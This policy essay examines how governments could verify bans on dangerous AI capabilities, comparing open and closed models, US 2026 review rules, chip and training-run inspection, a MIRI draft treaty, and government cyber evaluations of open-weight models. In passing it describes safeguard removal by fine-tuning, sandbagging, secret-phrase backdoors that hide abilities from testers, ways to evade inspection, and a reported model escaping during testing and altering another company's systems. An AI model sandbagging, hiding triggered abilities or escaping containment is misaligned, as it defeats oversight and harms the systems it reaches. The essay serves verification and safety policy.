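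Developers have more reason to hide their models as voluntary standards turn into bans with penalties, a shift Loke and Casper want. China's October draft could have a similar effect, because a company whose model was too good at cyberattacks to export could keep it in China, where foreign testers couldn't download it. That would be safer than publishing the model, but the US government would have to guess what the Chinese state could do with it. The draft's effect depends largely on the final text, since ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that it is unclear what counts as exporting an AI model.

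The Tech Policy Press article *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that it would be good to drive failed models underground, because ordinary companies and users would then avoid them. That makes sense as a way to limit use, but under a ban on possession it would make inspectors' job harder.

### Safety findings in a trade war

Loke and Casper concede that governments may be tempted to "weaponize safety standards", and there is already evidence of this. When CAISI released its evaluation of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Xiao recounts that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude.

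Repeatable tests offer some protection because, if CAISI shares its methods, DeepSeek can rerun the evaluation and dispute the scores. Outsiders can't investigate the Chinese allegation this way because they can't download Claude's weights. But Lutnick drew a commercial conclusion from test results, and his remark could mislead buyers even if every score were correct. A government can also choose tests it knows its rival will do badly on.

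The best remedy is probably for both countries to agree on the tests beforehand and apply them to their own models too. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* proposes something similar, in which a neutral body would set standards and authorised auditors would test every model for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. The article also suggests, however, that Washington could bar sites such as Hugging Face from hosting foreign open models that have not passed American safety certification. Chinese developers would have good reason to see this as a trade barrier.

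## The case for stricter scrutiny of openly released models

Testing a published model can show that it breaks a rule, but nobody can then take the model back. Suppose the university in the earlier example had confirmed the American agency's finding that the Chinese company's model shut down the replica grid in 30 of 100 attempts. The company could delete the files from its website, but everyone who had already downloaded them would still have a working copy. Some researchers conclude that open releases need stricter scrutiny than closed models, and need it before publication.

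### What a developer gives up by publishing

In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released the same year. That model had over 3 million monthly downloads when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) made this comparison.

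Users can also remove the safeguards. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned for this purpose. They also report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They think enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, so developers can only make removal expensive.

The developer of an open model also can't see who is using it. The operator of a closed model can check who its customers are, watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. A criminal who repeatedly asks a closed model how to take over a water plant's controls may lose the account and leave a record for investigators. If he runs a downloaded model on his own computer, nobody else sees the requests. Without such records, past harm is hard to measure. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet seen widespread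 catastrophic misuse of open models, but they don't take that as evidence of safety.

Removing dangerous material from the training data is probably the most promising safeguard that could survive publication. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which this significantly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats. One filtering method used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training, but it also removed many harmless documents. Another team found its filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

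Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose "tiered" release, in which developers may publish a model only with credible evidence that they can control its risks. At present each company decides for itself whether to publish. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By July 2025 DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure weapons skill, so the comparison suggests, but doesn't show, that R1 carried a similar risk.

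A published model can't be recalled, which is a serious problem for a treaty that relies on outsiders downloading models and testing them. The testers would catch the developer only after the banned capability had spread, and no penalty could reverse that. If inspectors found an army's secret model, the army could still delete it. Until then, though, the army would have the capability and might use it more effectively than any criminal could. Irreversibility is therefore a reason for stricter rules on releasing models, but not for weaker rules on possessing them.

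### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Almost any useful model could help somebody do harm, and so could a search engine. Defenders of open models, including Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, therefore ask about marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

The difficulty is in deciding what "without it" means. Suppose a company wants to publish a model that is good at attacking power grids, and that criminals with the model would black out 10 utilities a year. (These numbers are invented too.)

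| What the release is compared with | Blackouts a year without it | Blackouts a year with it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines and ordinary hacking tools | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Those tools plus a closed model whose safeguards mostly hold | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Those tools plus an open model already in circulation | 9 | 10 | 1 |

The company would prefer to use the baseline in the last row and its critics the one in the first, and both calculations would be correct. The company might also argue that a rival will publish an equally good model in three months anyway. Against the first baseline, its own release would add 8 blackouts a year for a quarter of a year, or 2 in total. This argument is easy to make because Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by only 6 to 12 months. But if every developer makes it, each will excuse its own release by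 pointing to the next one.

The right baseline for a decision about one model is the world without that model, including any similar open models already in circulation. OpenAI used existing open models as a baseline in its worst-case study of gpt-oss. Suppose a similar open model is already available, so blocking a new one would prevent only 1 blackout a year. A government that approves every release adding no more than 1 blackout a year could approve eight in a row and see the annual total rise from 2 to 10. A government setting a general policy should therefore compare a world with the whole series of releases to a world without it.

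A capability ban partly avoids this problem because its limit stays fixed regardless of which models are already available. Those models still affect how much the ban achieves, since enforcing it against the ninth model over the limit does much less good than enforcing it against the first. The benefits of a new model also have to be measured against what existing models already provide, and the utilities would use the new model too, to look for security holes in their own networks.

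### What the American government asked for in 2026

Irreversibility seems to call for heavier duties on open developers. American federal policy in 2026 apparently went the other way.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". A rejected May draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The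 order expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, and it doesn't distinguish between open and closed models.

The distinction comes from the framework, which officials previewed to companies on 4 August. The White House has not published it, so this account relies on press reports. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, citing several people briefed on the meetings, reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it says nothing in it restricts open models after their release. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) confirmed it too, but added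 that officials were considering whether to include open models later.

So the exemption very probably existed in August, although these reporters may have relied on some of the same people. Ramkumar's sources expected the review to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and thought SpaceX and Meta might escape it. Axios reported that during the 30 days a company would limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. The wait before public release could be longer than 30 days, because under the order that period comes before release to trusted partners.

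Closed developers had reason to take the review seriously even though it was voluntary. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July reports that in June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which in effect forced the company to withdraw them. A White House official said the timing of releases was entirely up to the companies. But executives told Ramkumar's newspaper that skipping the review would be risky, and OpenAI delayed its latest models while officials finished the framework. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

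The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed which models it covers as an open question. On 29 September six companies had signed a separate one-page accord promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The signatories include Meta and Nvidia, which both publish open models. In December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027 (Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The accord includes some companies that the framework may have left out, but they will choose their own auditors.

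Federal testers can still download an open model after its release, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's, but the public is less likely to see the results. The centre has a new name and no permanent leader, and it has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

### The dispute over the exemption

Defenders of the exemption mostly appeal to innovation. Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association campaigned for open models in the summer, when officials were suggesting restrictions on Chinese ones. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models, arguing in part that they lower costs across industries (Dille, 2026, in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

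Others think that including open models would be impractical. The framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), referring to advanced open models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba. American companies cooperate because they want the government's goodwill, and Chinese companies have much less reason to. That explains why the framework leaves out Chinese models, but not why it exempts open models from American companies such as Nvidia, which presumably want the goodwill too. Defenders of that exemption have to argue that review would slow American open models down while Chinese rivals published without it.

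Mark MacCarthy, writing for Tech Policy Press, wants the government to review open models as well. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in excusing the new version from testing for that reason. (Meta might escape the framework anyway, but the argument applies to any company that decides to publish.)

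He also answers the objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. He says users can also strip safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their output. This is a weak reply for someone who wants open releases reviewed, because if criminals can already get dangerous help from closed models, an open release adds less harm. A better reply is that a review doesn't have to rely on safeguards. The benchmark in the June order measures cyber capability, which testers can assess with the safeguards switched off.

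MacCarthy disputes the objection that no government could enforce a ban on a published model. He says most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. Enforcement through these companies would stop many ordinary users, but not a foreign army that already has a copy. He concedes that offshore users are a problem and looks to cooperation with China for a solution. He would also make American safety rules a condition of selling in the American market, which is in tension with his and Schonander's warning against pressing Beijing to restrict open release.

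The exemption will be harder to defend if open models catch up with closed ones at hacking, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out. Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 that the EU's AI Act could create a two-tier system, with rigorous scrutiny for closed models and minimal oversight for equally capable open ones. The American framework, as reporters describe it, comes close to such a system. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests a compromise in which leading American developers would get an antitrust exemption to cooperate on security and, in return, would regularly publish capable models that had passed independent risk evaluations.

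Officials largely left open developers out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A small company that hopes to publish a very capable model therefore can't read the terms of its own exemption or tell how easily officials could withdraw it.

### Two meanings of "uneven burden"

The American exemption may be a counterexample to the claim that AI rules burden open developers more, depending on what "burden" means. A rule can impose unequal duties by requiring more of some developers than of others. It can also require the same of everyone but lead to unequal detection, because inspectors can check only some developers.

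The August framework reportedly places heavier duties on closed developers, while tiered release would place the heavier duties on open developers. Critics of capability bans object that violations by open developers are easier to detect, and exempting those developers from domestic review doesn't address that objection. A government could grant the exemption and still sign a treaty under which foreign testers could detect violations only by open developers.

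Legislators can remove unequal duties by redrafting the rule, but detection will remain unequal until inspectors get access to closed models. A heavier duty on closed developers is one way to provide that access. In the earlier example, a closed developer with a 0.1 chance of detection faced an expected penalty of 1 and kept a capability worth 2. If a 30-day review raised that chance to 0.5, the expected penalty would be 5 and the developer would give up the capability. Exempting open models from such a review makes some sense because anyone can test them, but those tests would come after publication.

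However, the American review does this only for the American government. It is unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner, so the review may not help the Chinese government learn whether a closed American model complies with a ban. The framework also covers only models that companies bring to the government, so it provides no way to inspect the models an army builds for itself.

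## The case for inspecting developers and computing hardware instead of published models

Some verification specialists would rather start by inspecting training than wait for a company to submit or publish a finished model. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and usually hundreds of skilled people, whether a company plans to publish the weights or an army plans to keep them secret. If inspectors checked the chips and the people, they could apply one rule to both.

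Three reports work out how to inspect developers and computing hardware. Harack and colleagues cover the widest range of agreements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on computing that uses thousands of chips for months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments such as those of the United States and China could check each other. The reports largely agree, but they are not independent, because Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage each helped to write two of them.

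All three focus on chips because they are physical objects that few companies can make, whereas an engineer can copy data and algorithms onto a small drive. Electricity is easier to measure, but it has so many other uses that tracking it would intrude on ordinary industry.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors would first establish where the chips are. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors in them, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential to producing those processors. Inspectors at the factories could record each new chip and track it to a declared data centre and eventually to its destruction. They would also need access to factories in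 China, which has a growing chip industry of its own.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Governments would have to search sales records and require owners to report them. Inspectors would then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. A less intrusive method would have each chip answer signals from servers around the world. The delay in each reply would show roughly how far the chip is from that server. This method depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

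Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Harack and colleagues assume that this will soon be nearly as efficient as training at one site. If they are right, inspectors will have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

### Checking what the chips did

The operator of a data centre that inspectors know about can still break the rules, so it would also have to declare what it ran. For a training run, the declaration would include the code, the data and copies of the weights saved at intervals. Inspectors would pick a few intervals at random, load the weights saved at the start of each, run the declared code on the declared data, and check that the result roughly matched the weights saved at the end. If the army had trained a model for attacking power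 grids and declared a translation program, the inspectors' weights should not match the saved ones.

An operator might fabricate a convincing series of saved weights for a training run that never happened. Researchers have designed further tests to catch this, but Baker and colleagues still list it as an unsolved problem.

Re-running can confirm the declared work, but the operator might also have done undeclared work. Inspectors would compare the declared total with what the chips could have done in that time, using power meters and other sensors to estimate how heavily the chips were used. If the declarations account for nearly all the available chip time, too little is left for a forbidden run.

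Inspectors could also restrict training without looking at anybody's code. With current methods, chips training a model together have to exchange far more data than chips running a finished one. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and allow only a slow connection between groups. The chips could still run finished models for users, but the groups couldn't efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access to the site.

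Baker and colleagues sort the possible checks into six layers. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. The three that rely on people are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. In principle, each layer could verify compliance by itself, and the layers would back each other up.

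They also warn that a cheat will look for the weakest check. Suppose, using invented numbers, that inspectors have a 0.9 chance of catching a false declaration but only a 0.15 chance of finding a hidden data centre. The army will use a hidden data centre, so its chance of detection is 0.15. In the earlier example, where the capability was worth 2 and the penalty was 10, cheating was worthwhile whenever that chance was below 0.2. Excellent monitoring of declared sites would therefore not deter this army.

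### The people who train models

It is hard to train a leading model without many people knowing. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and those lists probably leave out many staff who build and maintain data centres. A treaty could give these people regular private meetings with inspectors, anonymous ways to report and financial rewards. Inspectors could also interview them and look for inconsistencies.

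Biopreparat's weapons work at some forty sites stayed secret for years until a senior scientist defected, which is a warning against relying on whistleblowers. A government can weaken both whistleblowing and interviews by picking a small, loyal team and watching it closely, so these two layers of verification may be less independent than they look. AI may also take over much of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who could disclose the work.

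Checks on developers would probably work better in open societies, where whistleblowers have more protection. Chip counts and power meters depend less on the political system. If the aim is to avoid burdening open societies more than closed ones, these technical checks matter most, but they are also the furthest from ready.

### Testing a closed model without revealing it

Hardware checks can also help inspectors test what a model can do. The army won't hand over its weights, and the inspectors may not want the army to see their tests in advance. Confidential computing, a security feature of some recent chips, could keep both secret. The two sides first agree on a program. The army then supplies its weights and the inspectors supply their tests, both encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only for that program. The chip then outputs only a short result, perhaps just "pass" or "fail", with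 a digital signature showing that the agreed program produced it.

If nobody trusts the chips enough for that, inspectors could bring their own computers to a guarded building. The inspectors would secure the machines, while the army controlled the room, blocked radio signals and searched people as they left. The army would see how much information left the building and could limit it to the agreed amount.

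Either way, inspectors have to know that they are testing the right model, because the army could offer them a harmless one and keep the dangerous one elsewhere. The declarations help because inspectors can check that the weights under test came from a training run they have already verified.

The agreed program could in principle fine-tune the model before testing it, which would let inspectors do much of what they could do with a downloaded copy. But they would lose some freedom to improvise. A human tester needs to see intermediate results to plan the next attack on the replica grid, and those results reveal more about the model. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do this work instead, since someone could wipe their memories afterwards.

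The UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The pilot is encouraging for testing cooperative companies, but it's poor evidence about a state that wants to cheat. Security features in chips have a mixed record. In 2020, researchers including a graduate student broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification.

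### How soon this could work

The reports differ more on timing than on methods. Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing if they started today, but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they rate verification as "very limited" now and "limited" after those five years. Their estimates allow for secretive militaries and rapid technical progress. But the five years begin only when governments make a serious effort, which nothing obliges them to do.

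Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that physical inspections could start immediately. They thought engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-resistant monitoring device in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips. The vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research first. Baker and colleagues likewise think the checks that rely on people could start soonest. They expect that a determined state could get around the technical checks until research makes substantial progress.

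Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that monitoring features inside chips would take two to five years to develop to a good standard. More than a year later, they knew of no significant progress and thought the best estimate was another two to five years.

### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues wrote the most detailed treaty based on these methods. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to end in catastrophe if anyone builds it with present methods. Their draft of November 2025 would have the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent that. It sets limits in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations that a computer performs during training:

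- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Anyone who plans a run above 10²² FLOP must report it and get approval first.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the same three figures, and Scher and colleagues kept the limits of 10²⁴ and 10²² in a 2026 conference version.

A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show its code and data to a new international body. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw something worrying. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, governments would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

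These limits are low enough that the treaty would have banned both DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. Both are open-weight models, but the treaty would also have banned them if their developers had planned to keep them secret, so in this respect the draft treats open and closed developers alike.

The draft treaty is less even-handed about inspection. The international body could allow foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities and rely more on automated checks there. Scher and colleagues included this to make the treaty easier for armies and intelligence agencies to accept, and they admit that it could seem unfair. Washington and Beijing are unlikely to accept even this lighter version. Under the draft, a council approves short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. Its only initial members are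 the United States and China, and it acts by consensus, so either government could apparently block an inspection of its own army.

### What a training run takes

The time a run needs follows from its size and the number of chips:

days = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × 86,400).

The chip counts in the table are based on an assumed speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how easily a government could find that many chips in one place.

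| Run | Chips | Days | Chip-days | Finding a cluster of this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP, a very large new model | 100,000 | 29 | 2.9 million | Easy |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit | 1,000 | 29 | 29,000 | Unclear |
| 10²² FLOP, fine-tuning an existing model | 100 | 3 | 290 | Close to the size where it gets quite difficult |

A cheat can also use fewer chips for longer. That doesn't help much with the largest run, which would take 1,000 chips almost eight years, but 100 chips could finish the 10²⁴ run in less than ten months.

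Measurement error at a declared site can also hide small runs. A fleet of 100,000 chips provides 36.5 million chip-days a year. If inspectors cannot account for 1 per cent of them, those 365,000 chip-days would be far too few for the 10²⁶ run, but enough for 12 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP or more than 1,200 of the fine-tuning runs. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale computing out of their scheme because monitoring it would require more precise methods and might intrude on consumer hardware.

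The draft treaty also tries to cover smaller runs, and this is where it looks weakest. MIRI's researchers concede in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that the limit of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable". Scher and colleagues, who assume faster chips than the table does, calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At that speed, a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could exceed the 10²³ FLOP limit for further training of an existing model after 73 days.

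### A limit on computing is not a capability ban

A more basic objection is that FLOP measure the computation used to train a model, whereas a capability ban concerns what the model can do. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and testers can identify a dangerous model only after it exists. A limit on computation can at least apply before training.

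A model's size is not a reliable measure of its danger. The draft allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars because a large model might be harmless. A small model might still be dangerous, since Baker and colleagues note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. Attacking power grids could be one such purpose. The army in the earlier example might download a good published model and fine-tune it on records of network intrusions, using 100 chips for three days. It would then have the banned capability while complying with every limit on new training runs.

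The problem grows as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 4 × 10²² after three years, and a developer could train it in a month with 37 chips instead of 1,000. A commenter on MIRI's explanation of its limits raised the more extreme possibility that superintelligence might need only 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 27 hours on one H100. Enforcement would then be very impractical.

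The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. Inspectors would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers, which Scher and colleagues consider manageable because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But research restrictions would probably bring back the uneven burden, because a foreign government can read what a university publishes but not a secret laboratory's notes.

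Baker and colleagues don't expect any such limit to last indefinitely. They see verification mainly as a way to watch the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

### Narrowing what inspectors have to test

Hardware checks can still help to enforce a capability ban, because they reduce the number of models that inspectors have to examine directly. If inspectors can account for the large training runs, they can list the large models those runs produced and test each one confidentially, whether or not its developer plans to publish it. Without that list, they would have to rely on the army to disclose which models it had.

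The tests could also allow for fine-tuning that inspectors would miss. If a developer could hide a run of 10²² FLOP, inspectors could use that much compute to fine-tune the model to attack the replica grid before testing it. This would take about 290 chip-days for each model, a small amount compared with training. A model that still failed would be a less promising starting point for a secret programme, although the army might have better data or methods than the inspectors. Inspectors could do the same with published models.

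Chip records would still be little help in finding small models trained from scratch, or large ones that a government trained before the treaty and never declared. Inspectors would have to rely instead on intelligence and on people willing to talk.

The case for inspecting developers and hardware is strongest for abilities that only a very large new model could have. If a published model can already attack power grids after a little fine-tuning, an army can download it, and inspecting future training runs will not take it away. Hardware checks are therefore more useful the earlier they start.

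Inspecting developers and hardware might also favour closed models. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre and monitoring that site closely, so that inspectors know about every running copy. A closed developer could accept this and still sell access to its model, but an open developer couldn't, because nobody could keep track of the copies once the weights were published.

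## What testing released weights can and cannot prove

Inspectors who have a model's weights, whether from a public website or inside a guarded room, learn much more from a success than from a failure. Suppose a team downloads a model and tells it to attack a replica of a utility's network, and the model shuts off the power. If other teams can repeat the result, the model has the ability, even if it often fails. If the model instead fails a thousand times, it may lack the ability, or the team may have given it the wrong tools, described the task badly or stopped each attempt too early.

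When a model fails all 100 independent attempts at a task, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true success rate is below about 3 per cent. That limit holds only for the prompts, tools and time they allowed, and an attacker may have better prompts and tools, or more time.

White-box access lets testers rule out more of the alternative explanations, since they can retrain a model that refuses or seems unpractised. Suppose inspectors start out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the model can attack power grids. If it can, a test through a chat page has a 50 per cent chance of showing it, and a test with the weights has a 90 per cent chance. After a failed test through the chat page, the chance that the model has the ability drops to 33 per cent. After a failed test with the weights, it drops to 9 per cent. (These numbers are invented too.)

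The 90 per cent is the hardest number to justify, because inspectors rarely know how good their methods are. They can get some idea by practising on models whose abilities a colleague has hidden. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has used an "auditing game" to evaluate ten ways of detecting sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance.

A developer might also train a model to show an ability only when given a secret phrase, and even testers who have the weights could miss it. A joint report on Chinese models from the House Homeland Security Committee (November 2026) warned that their behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

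### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

A worst-case test trains or equips a model to do as well as possible at a dangerous task, then measures the result. OpenAI ran one on its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker would retrain, so they retrained gpt-oss-120b themselves.

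Their imagined attacker had technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero and left its general ability intact. They then trained it to answer specialist biology questions using a web browser, and to solve 264 hacking puzzles, mostly from security competitions, that required breaking into deliberately flawed software.

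They compared the results with those of three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and of OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level at which its safety policy treats a model as significantly increasing the risk of severe harm.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other tests. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above the DeepSeek model with a browser.

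The extra training made little difference to gpt-oss's hacking ability. Any gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and gpt-oss stayed behind o3. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, every model scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches, so more hacking practice probably wouldn't have helped much.

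They concluded that the release might add slightly to what open models could do in biology but wouldn't substantially advance it. OpenAI took this into account when it decided to publish.

OpenAI didn't retrain the Chinese models it used for comparison. It therefore underestimated what attackers could already do with them and probably overstated what gpt-oss would add, which strengthens its conclusion about added risk. A capability ban, however, depends on whether the model itself crosses a fixed limit, and the study may have underestimated what gpt-oss can do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and their tools were simple, and that better ones might have brought out more capability. The results are good evidence about a well-funded criminal in 2025, but weaker evidence about an army, which could spend far more and use records of real intrusions.

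### METR's review of the method

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the study's method for OpenAI and published an account in October 2025. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. In the first draft OpenAI showed METR, the researchers had tried the method on a different model, o4-mini. OpenAI accepted only suggestions its staff could carry out in 14 business days. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says the approval process changed none of its conclusions, but that it removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request.

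METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It wanted more training on tasks like the protocol test, since that was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not outperformed human experts. It also asked OpenAI to separate failures caused by refusal from failures caused by inability, and to state its assumptions about the attacker's money, skills and data. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, while METR's table lists eight. METR considered five of the six urgent ones implemented.

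The sixth was a request for clear criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI answered that it weighs test results together with other evidence. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

For a treaty, this is the most serious of METR's criticisms. If only the developer knows which score counts as too dangerous, outsiders can repeat every test and still not know whether the model passed. METR would prefer developers to publish fixed thresholds. As a compromise, it suggests that they update the thresholds regularly and share them with the public or outside reviewers before any evaluation that uses them.

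### What governments found in later open models

Government testers have since examined much stronger open models, mainly for their hacking ability. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published its results on 1 May (CAISI 2026). UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* followed in July with results for the same model and for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. On 23 July the two institutes released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Beijing company Moonshot. The table starts with CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which NIST published in September 2025.

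| Published | Testers | Open model | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | The best American model solved over 20 per cent more hacking and software tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | An estimated 32 per cent on hard hacking puzzles, against 71 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5; about 8 months behind across five fields |
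| July 2026 | UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with a closed model released 5 months earlier on short hacking tasks, but weaker on a long simulated attack |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking |
| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Completed a simulated network attack in 1 of 10 attempts |

The simulated attack on which Kimi K3 succeeded once has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control in 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20.

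The single complete run still shows that the capability exists. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone directs it to and gives it a way in. But the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack route that its builders had deliberately included. Success there proves only that the model can attack similar networks, and a working power company would be considerably harder to attack.

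None of these was a worst-case test. UK AISI made no special effort to bring out the models' best performance and says its setup probably underestimates them slightly. A study like OpenAI's might therefore find more capability in the same weights, but only running one would show how much more.

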